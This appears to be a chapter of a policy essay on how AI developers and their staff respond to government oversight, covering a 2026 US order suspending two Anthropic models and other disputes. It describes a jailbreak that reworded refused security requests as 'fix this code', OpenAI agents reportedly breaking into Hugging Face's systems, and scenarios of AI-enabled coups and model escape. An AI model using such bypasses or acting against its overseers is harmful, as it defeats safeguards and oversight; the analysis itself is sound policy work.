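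In *Governing the gap* (2011), Huising and Silbey followed a research university that was trying to make more than 500 laboratories comply with safety rules. Federal inspectors had recorded over 3,000 violations in five days, although both sides considered all but one minor. The university hired coordinators to oversee compliance, but they soon found that the rules lacked the detail they needed. For example, city regulations required clear corridors, but bicycles, freezers and running experiments lined the walls. A safety specialist could judge each corridor from experience but could not give a number that applied to all of them. If the coordinators guessed wrong, a city inspector might empty the building and ruin experiments.

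The coordinators met every week, compared problems, asked people all over the university for advice, and settled on general policies with local exceptions. Huising and Silbey call the result "close to compliant". They think it required outside pressure, free time in the coordinators' schedules and managers who did not micromanage. Senior managers never saw how the coordinators achieved this, so a manager at such an organisation could honestly assure a regulator that the official system worked, but not know why.

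Near-compliance is good enough for some orders, since a nearly clear corridor is nearly as safe as an empty one. But if a company deletes 19 of 20 copies of a dangerous model, someone can still copy the twentieth. Skilled staff also adjust rules to suit their own habits. *Co-opting regulation*, based on 17 months in a bioscience laboratory, describes professionals using their own judgement to fit safety regulations into their expert practice. Huising and Silbey's *Constructing Consequences for Non-Compliance in Academic Laboratories* (2013) shows that faculty members were largely shielded from the consequences when their laboratories broke the rules. A regulator that expects researchers to interpret an order sensibly must therefore say which parts they cannot adjust.

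### Who may speak to outsiders

Companies influence their staff's candour most directly through confidentiality rules. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company had been investigating a leak about the design of its models, and that its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside OpenAI. According to the article, they examined the three employees' phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to him on Signal, a messaging app.

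OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It had not approved Signal for work, but says using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal, with company secrets removed, that developers should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Korbak was on the team that worked with METR, the outside evaluator, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR had engaged Greenblatt to help read the records. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked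 the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

We cannot tell whose account is right without the messages and the exact wording of the policies. Greenblatt is not a government official, so the case is no evidence that OpenAI punishes people for talking to the state. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) stress that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on self-regulation that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing proves little by itself, and the three write as advocates who help whistleblowers.

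A government should worry more about Korbak's remark to the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. Even a justified dismissal can have that effect when the remaining staff cannot tell what was permitted. Officials often depend on outside evaluators to learn what goes on inside a developer, so they learn less when employees are nervous of talking to evaluators.

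AI developers have secrets worth protecting, and OpenAI's staff had complained that it protected them badly. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that employees were raising security concerns even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after an outsider had broken into the company's internal messages. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

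OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security, reviews its internal tools regularly and stores its most sensitive work separately with restricted access. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. Two months later federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

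The warnings Reuters describes went to managers and directors, who were free to decide that other things mattered more. The American government had an obvious interest in whether foreign states could steal the technology, and a staff norm of raising problems internally did not serve that interest very well. Letting everyone talk to anyone would not help either, since these employees were complaining about loose handling of information. A company could keep its secrets from spies and still be open with the state if its policy specified which officials and evaluators staff may approach and what staff may tell them. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules of this kind for dealing with auditors.

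### How long staff will have leverage

Employees can defy a company, or a government acting through it, only if the company would struggle to replace them. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but outstanding researchers still earn $5 million a year or more. The commentary calls such staff society's first and last line of defence, because they know the technology and may care more about its risks than their leaders do. It also concedes that probably no single employee could stop a release, and that executives control the budgets.

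A guess about 100 people is weak evidence, but the 2023 revolt, which restored a chief executive, shows that AI staff can have enormous leverage when they act together. Scarce experts can obstruct a government by rejecting a lawful order, but they can also protect its oversight by refusing to help their company deceive an inspector.

Automation could weaken both effects. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that power has always depended on human cooperation, since even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer have to persuade anyone. In one of its scenarios, an AI developer replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits, but managers decide these would harm productivity. The system then carries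 out unethical instructions that a human team might have questioned.

The same system might carry out a regulator's withdrawal order within minutes and without complaint. But if the company's leaders decided to hide a copy of the model, fewer people would know and be able to tell an official. Forethought therefore wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security, and wants independent groups to test whether they do. Forethought presents this as a risk to prepare for from systems far more capable than those of 2025, rather than as a measured trend.

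Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude had led. The company has a commercial interest in impressive figures, although it has also publicly expressed concern about the pace of progress.

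The percentage of work done by AI, even if accurate, would be a poor measure of staff's leverage. Suppose AI did 90 per cent of the work of running a model, but only four people had the knowledge and access to do the rest. Each of those four would be harder to replace than any engineer is today, and a government that needed the model shut down would depend on them completely. Staff lose their leverage only when the company can carry out the essential steps without them. A regulator could ask each developer which steps of a shutdown still need a person, and how many of its employees can perform them.

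## What happens when a binding government order arrives

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off that night. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model. Reporters reconstructed much of the day from accounts by unnamed officials and people close to the companies, most of whom had an interest in how the events were reported.

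### The phone call and the letter

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that wanted to defend their own systems. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was available to the public. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government the release date several times and that the government did not object.

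The trouble began on Thursday, during a call with White House officials about something else. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

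Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The deadline passed with the models still running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

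The call and the letter were different kinds of demand, though some accounts treat them as one. As far as anyone has shown, the call had no legal force, so Anthropic was free to refuse it, and did. The letter was a binding order, and the company obeyed it in less than five hours.

Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered the company's foreign employees in the United States, because American law treats giving them access as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Lutnick had not told it to switch anything off, and in principle it could have gone on serving Americans.

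### Nineteen days

NDTV, citing the New York Times, reports that the explanation Anthropic's management gave employees changed several times. Some workers first heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard that someone had discovered a serious vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one of them asked. Nearly a week after the order, many still had little idea why the government had issued it.

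Technical staff did much of the negotiating. Senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce Department officials on Monday. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a letter that allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

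Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and assign staff and computing power to joint research.

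### What the government wanted and why Anthropic objected

Officials gave several reasons for the order, the most immediate being the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter also referred to a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Bloomberg's reporters read the same letter and wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions can be right if he named a type of risk that the law recognises but offered no evidence that it was present.

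An official gave Axios another reason (*Scoop*, 2026): the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that nobody knew what evidence lay behind the suspicion, and Anthropic says officials never raised it with the company. Trust was already low. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then learned from Anthropic that the company had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

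These reasons call for different remedies. A better classifier would deal with a jailbreak but would not strengthen the government's own computers. An engineer who wanted to satisfy the government could not have worked out from these reasons whether to write new software, drop a customer or wait.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blamed Anthropic. He said officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" imposed controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* adds that Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Both sides agree that Amodei thought the bypass was minor and kept the model online, but they disagree about whether there was anything serious to fix. Anthropic later built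 a classifier that could block the technique, which supports Sacks's case a little. But the classifier took about two weeks to build, so Anthropic could have complied with an order to act within 90 minutes only by withdrawing the model.

The technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied much of it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review faulty code for security problems, but repaired the code when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its answers into scripts by hand. Moussouris told Axios that defenders need exactly this kind of help. In only one case did Fable 5 write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

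Anthropic's main objection was that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed by some narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new models. It also objected to the procedure. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amodei had argued earlier that month for giving the government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. The company still wanted the government to have this power, but under a law that set a transparent process and based decisions on technical facts.

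The order may not have been lawful either. Customers use these models remotely, and export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) thinks the statutes look broad enough at first sight, but that how they apply to a model that stays in the United States while people abroad use it is unsettled. Anthropic negotiated rather than asking a court to decide.

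### Why the engineers' motives remain unknown

The company complied with the order within hours while saying publicly that it considered the order wrong. That is close to the standard of responsiveness set out at the start, but we can infer much less from it about the engineers who disabled the models that Friday evening. They may have respected the law, feared prosecution, trusted Amodei's judgement, or done what a manager told them to do.

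The earlier inequality, g ≤ m × s × p + n, helps explain why the staff's motives are so hard to infer. Anyone with an account could see whether Fable 5 was still answering, so the chance of detection, m, was practically 1. With the invented values used before (g = 10, s = 0.5, p = 40), the expected penalty is then 20, and people comply as long as n is at least −10. Staff who felt a fairly strong moral duty to keep the model running would therefore have complied, just like staff who deeply respected the Commerce Department. A better test of their norms would be whether foreign employees stopped using the models internally that night, because officials had no easy way to check.

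The order was also fairly easy to obey. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and it could restore the two it had withdrawn as soon as the government allowed. Engineers might react differently to an order that shut down every product for a year, or required them to destroy a model they had spent months building. Some might leave for a competitor, and those who stayed might look harder for loopholes, but nineteen days is too short to tell.

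Cost seems to have mattered to the company too. A few weeks before the shutdown, according to a source close to Anthropic, the government asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and it quickly did. That request had no more obvious legal force than the phone call of 12 June. Anthropic may have treated the two differently because it lost one customer in the first case and stood to lose its new flagship product in the second.

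Staff at other companies may have become less candid. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. One person's account of some jokes is slight evidence, but a workforce that regards telling the government about a safety flaw as snitching has a norm that works against regulators. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. If reporting a fault leads to a shutdown within a day, people will want to be very sure before they report one.

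### Do people obey authorities that they consider fair?

The American psychologist Tom Tyler offers one reason why the way a government issues an order might matter. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked about their dealings with the police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate said they broke the law less, and their belief in that legitimacy mattered more than whether they expected to get caught. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure had been fair, even when the outcome went against them.

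People generally call a procedure fair when they can tell their side of the story, the decision-maker is neutral and treats them with respect, and its motives seem sincere. An explanation helps with several of these because it lets people see that someone considered their arguments.

Tyler's Chicago respondents reported their own behaviour, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and found plenty of evidence that people who perceive fair treatment are more obedient, but little that treating people more fairly makes them more obedient. Experiments have given mixed results. When police in Queensland followed a script designed to make roadside breath tests seem fairer, drivers thought better of them, but a similar trial in Scotland did not reproduce the benefit.

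The June order does poorly by Tyler's criteria. Amodei could argue his case by telephone, but he received no written evidence to respond to. The order singled out one company, which was already fighting the administration over military contracts. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos. That would be a neutral reason if the government also applied it to the next model that capable.

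Tyler's theory is most useful for explaining why people obey when punishment is unlikely, so Anthropic's prompt compliance does not refute it. Unfair treatment should damage voluntary cooperation, such as reporting a fault that officials would never have found, more than it damages compliance. Anthropic promised more cooperation after the order, but it also wanted its models back, so the promise is weak evidence of goodwill. Employees heard about the order from managers whose explanations kept changing, so they may have blamed the company as much as the government for their confusion.

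Governments sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence, such as protecting a spy. They could still brief a few employees with security clearances, or promise a written explanation within a week, so that staff have something better than rumours to rely on.

### Apple and the FBI

Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 went very differently. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and investigators recovered a locked iPhone that one of the killers had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this feature and let the FBI try passcodes quickly. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders necessary to their work.

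Apple refused to write the software and asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that a tool for opening one phone would endanger all the others, and estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to make it. In March the New York Times reported that some Apple engineers said they might refuse to do the work or might resign. On 28 March the government dropped the case because someone else had found a way into the phone.

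Apple's order was fairer by Tyler's standards, since it came from a judge, the government gave its reasons publicly, and Apple had several days to object. Yet it met more resistance than Lutnick's unexplained letter. A fair procedure can make resistance easier by giving a company a lawful way to resist. Apple could argue its case before doing anything irreversible, whereas Anthropic had to stop first and argue afterwards.

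The content of the orders probably mattered more. The government wanted Anthropic to stop providing something, which took a few people an evening, but it wanted Apple to write software that its engineers had spent years trying to make impossible. For engineers who took pride in the phone's security, writing it meant breaking their own professional norm.

Nobody knows whether Apple's engineers would have refused, as they said they would. People often predict their own conduct badly, and these engineers had their employer on their side. Refusing would have been much harder if Apple had lost in court and told them to start work. The threat was still of some use to Apple, because a court can fine a firm that disobeys but cannot write the software itself.

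### What the law can and cannot make people do

Governments can compel a company to provide access, for example through a court warrant to copy records from its servers or an order requiring an employee to testify. They can also take assets, by imposing fines or seizing equipment, and order the company to stop an activity. Officials can usually verify compliance with these orders and, if the company resists, can often carry them out by force.

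Skilled work is much harder to compel. Johanna Wagner, an opera singer, agreed to sing at one London theatre and then accepted more money from another. In 1852 an English court forbade her to sing at the second theatre but admitted that it could not make her sing at the first. American courts follow the same rule for personal services, and the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits involuntary servitude. An engineer at a private company can therefore generally resign rather than carry out a government order.

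Governments can force people to work only in exceptional cases, mostly military. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that conscription is not involuntary servitude, and from 1950 the United States drafted doctors specifically for their skills. Even against its own employees, a government's main sanction is dismissal. In 1981 President Reagan gave striking air traffic controllers 48 hours to return to work and dismissed the more than 11,000 who did not. Supervisors and military controllers kept many flights going, but rebuilding the workforce took years.

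A government that took over an AI developer would still need its existing staff, since copying a model's weights is far easier than learning how to maintain and improve the model. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and had the companies' own presidents go on running them for the government. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that Truman had no power to seize the mills.

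The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. This power covers contracts "other than contracts of employment", so the president could use it to make a developer serve the armed forces first, but not to make a particular engineer stay in her job. Commerce Department rules also let suppliers reject a priority order for an item they do not supply. It is debatable whether a version of a model with its safeguards removed counts as such an item.

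Reluctant staff who stay can still do mediocre work, and officials would find this hard to detect. If a government orders a company to build a classifier and the classifier blocks 80 per cent of attacks, an outsider cannot easily tell whether its makers could have reached 99 per cent with more ingenuity.

The June case suggests that a government can get around this limit by blocking a product until the skilled work it wants is done. Commerce could not have forced Anthropic's researchers to invent a good classifier, but it could keep the company's best models off the market until they had one, which gave the researchers a strong reason to work hard.

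A government can use the same leverage to obtain concessions that have little to do with the original danger. Anthropic gave the government much more than a repair, including staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says these commitments are partly work it was already doing with the government and partly new proposals. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the episode amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. Staff may do good work under such pressure without accepting that the government was entitled to demand it.

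### Better procedures for stop orders

Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed rules for orders of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), the Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary assessment, but it would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

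Anthropic wants a federal judge, rather than officials, to decide whether to suspend a dangerous model. Politico obtained a draft bill that the company was circulating, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed this in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, officials could halt a model only if it foreseeably and imminently threatened to cause over $1 billion in damage, or to kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

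| Procedure | Who decides | What they must establish | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter of June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | A risk of use by foreign military intelligence; the letter gave no detailed evidence | It can apply for a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Written reasons, a time limit, an expedited hearing and review by a court |
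| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | An imminent danger above a fixed threshold of harm, from one of three causes | A judge must agree first, and no other agency may halt the model |

The June order would probably have failed under Anthropic's draft, because the government would have had to persuade a judge that a few minor software flaws threatened a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, although its draft would also subject it to compulsory testing and outside evaluation. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Bullock, who had criticised the June letter, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

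Requiring a judge's approval in advance would depart from the usual practice of stopping first and reviewing later. The main argument for that practice is speed, but judges can act quickly when they hear only one side. The magistrate in the Apple case issued her order on the day the government applied for it.

The threshold is a more serious difficulty, because officials would need strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, and most of that evidence would be inside the company. A government with a high burden of proof depends more on candid employees and evaluators, and if they stay silent it may be unable to act until the damage has begun. The FRONTIER Act reduces this dependence by allowing a short provisional order on weaker evidence. It would have let the Commerce Secretary stop Fable 5 on the same evening if he could make a preliminary case that the risk was catastrophic. He would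 also have had to tell Anthropic his reasons and what it must do to restore the model. The 45-day limit would not have shortened the actual controls, which lasted 18 days.

Penalties could also affect how individual staff respond to an order. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says that wilfully violating an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could bring up to ten years in prison. An engineer who knowingly kept a banned model running might therefore face a personal risk that European fines on companies do not create. This would give her a strong reason to refuse an employer's instruction to evade the order. But if the order was imprecise, fear of prison could also lead her to delete or disable far more than the government had asked for.

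Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, addresses whether staff would be able to comply. It would require large developers to maintain the technical means to shut a model down completely and to cut off individual users, according to the Office of Representative Lieu. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. In June, Anthropic was able to withdraw a model but not to cut off only foreign users, so the government's narrower order led to a worldwide shutdown.

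Congress could also require every order to specify the details that engineers would otherwise have to decide, and to name someone they can call about a doubtful case. The phone call at 1 p.m. on 12 June gave staff nothing they could check. The letter four hours later identified the models and the official responsible, but staff still had to guess what would satisfy him.

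## When staff refuse government work

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 within hours. That February, it had refused a Pentagon demand outright, which was legal because the Pentagon was asking it to accept a contract term. Employees of AI developers have also refused government work or pressed their employers to refuse it. Whether this makes them less responsive to oversight depends on what the government was entitled to demand and whether they refused openly.

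### Leaving, objecting and quietly doing less

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives them more reason to speak up. Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and came to suspect that the competition was part of the reason, because the customers most likely to make a fuss had switched to lorries and the railway's managers heard fewer complaints.

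AI developers can lose their critics in the same way. A researcher who dislikes her company's defence contract can join a competitor within weeks, and her remaining colleagues are, on average, more comfortable with it. The government gets a more willing team but may lose the person most likely to report that the system misidentifies people.

Critics who stay may also achieve little. Hirschman described how President Lyndon Johnson's White House tolerated doubters about the Vietnam War by giving them a recognised role. Johnson reportedly greeted one aide, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what Moyers would say, so they could discount it in advance, while he could feel that he had done his duty. A company that invites a pacifist employee to every meeting about defence work could easily discount their objections in the same way.

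Hirschman's scheme leaves out people who stay, say nothing and do the job badly. The political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates studied them in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997). They distinguished employees who shirk because they would rather do something else from those who shirk because they object to the policy, and both from saboteurs, who work to make the policy fail. Most of the American federal employees, social workers and police officers in their evidence worked hard most of the time, mainly because they believed in the job and saw colleagues doing it. Supervisors' power to reward and punish mattered less. These people had chosen public service, however, so the finding is only mildly reassuring about AI staff who joined a private company and were later given military work.

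Sabotage can look like ordinary office work. In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, wrote a manual for citizens of occupied countries who wanted to hinder the enemy. It advised office workers to insist on going through official channels, refer everything to large committees, and reopen decisions from the previous meeting. An AI engineer who wanted a military project to fail could ask for one more round of safety tests, and nobody could easily prove the tests were unnecessary.

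### Why open refusal leaves the government in charge

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening. But the public knew that two senior officials had thought the order was wrong, and the outcry soon forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

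Richardson could have agreed to fire Cox and then deliberately lost the paperwork. Nixon would have had neither the dismissal nor an explanation, and the public would have had nothing to judge. A government that knows staff have refused can find someone else, change the order, or go to court. It loses those options when staff secretly leave the work undone, because officials keep relying on it.

An engineer who has decided not to do a task can refuse openly or shirk by pretending to do it, and her choice depends on how much she would lose by refusing openly. With the invented values used earlier, the expected penalty for shirking was 4. If the penalty for open refusal is 2, perhaps because she gets a duller assignment, she has a reason to be open. If it is 15, because she would lose her job and unvested shares, she is better off by 11 if she pretends, and only a norm against deception that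 matters at least that much to her will keep her honest. An employer or government that punishes open refusal harshly may therefore get fewer refusals and more shirking.

Some refusals do harm even when staff make them openly. An engineer who refuses an hour before a deadline may leave no time to find a substitute, and very few people can do some tasks. If four people can do a job and each has a one-in-four chance of objecting, the chance that all four object is about 0.4 per cent, provided they decide independently. Colleagues who share a professional norm don't decide independently, so the real chance could be much higher.

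### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to sort through drone video with machine learning. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. The company said its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. Thousands of its employees nevertheless wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build technology for warfare.

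When the New York Times published the letter on 4 April 2018, more than 3,000 people had signed it. The total later reached about 4,000, roughly 5 per cent of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company. About a dozen employees had resigned by mid-May. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

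That June, Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had gone further than signing a letter. They had declined to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military work, but managers postponed it. The engineers were refusing a task from their employer, since the government had not ordered anyone to build the air gap.

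On 7 June Google published AI principles, promising not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, explaining that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

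It is hard to say how much the protest alone achieved. The Maven contract was small, at around $15 million, although internal emails mentioned that it could eventually grow to as much as $250 million a year. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, says only that the employees' objections "contributed" to the decision. Nolan also reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage, so the Pentagon kept the capability despite losing a supplier. In 2024 the army gave the data company Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version of Maven.

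Google and its staff did quite well on responsiveness. The company announced its decision about nine months before the contract ended and kept working until then. No evidence has emerged that anyone degraded the software in the meantime.

The protesters had won a change in company policy, which Google could reverse. In February 2025 it replaced the promises about weapons and surveillance in its principles with language about human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Protest inside the company had also become riskier. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices, which signing a letter does not do, but the dismissals probably made other employees more careful.

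Even so, staff tried again. Bloomberg Law's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that, according to the organisers, hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter that April asking Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified defence work. This time the company went ahead with the contract, and Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher mentioned earlier, resigned over it in July.

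### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

At Anthropic, the refusal came from the leadership. The best account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

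In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, then exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, made the "all lawful uses" clause compulsory in all the department's contracts to buy AI services.

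Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier as a danger to military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that he was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

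Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

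The new contract clause was the only part of the government's demands and announcements in which it told Anthropic itself to do something the company had not already offered to do.

| Date | What the government did | Kind of demand | What Anthropic had to do in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| From autumn 2025 | Asked for "all lawful uses" | Contract term | Nothing unless it signed |
| 24 February 2026 | Set a deadline and named the penalties | Threat | Nothing |
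| 27 February | The president told agencies to stop using Claude | Order to agencies | Nothing, though he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition |
| 27 February | Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic | Purported order to contractors | Nothing, though he also said it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months |
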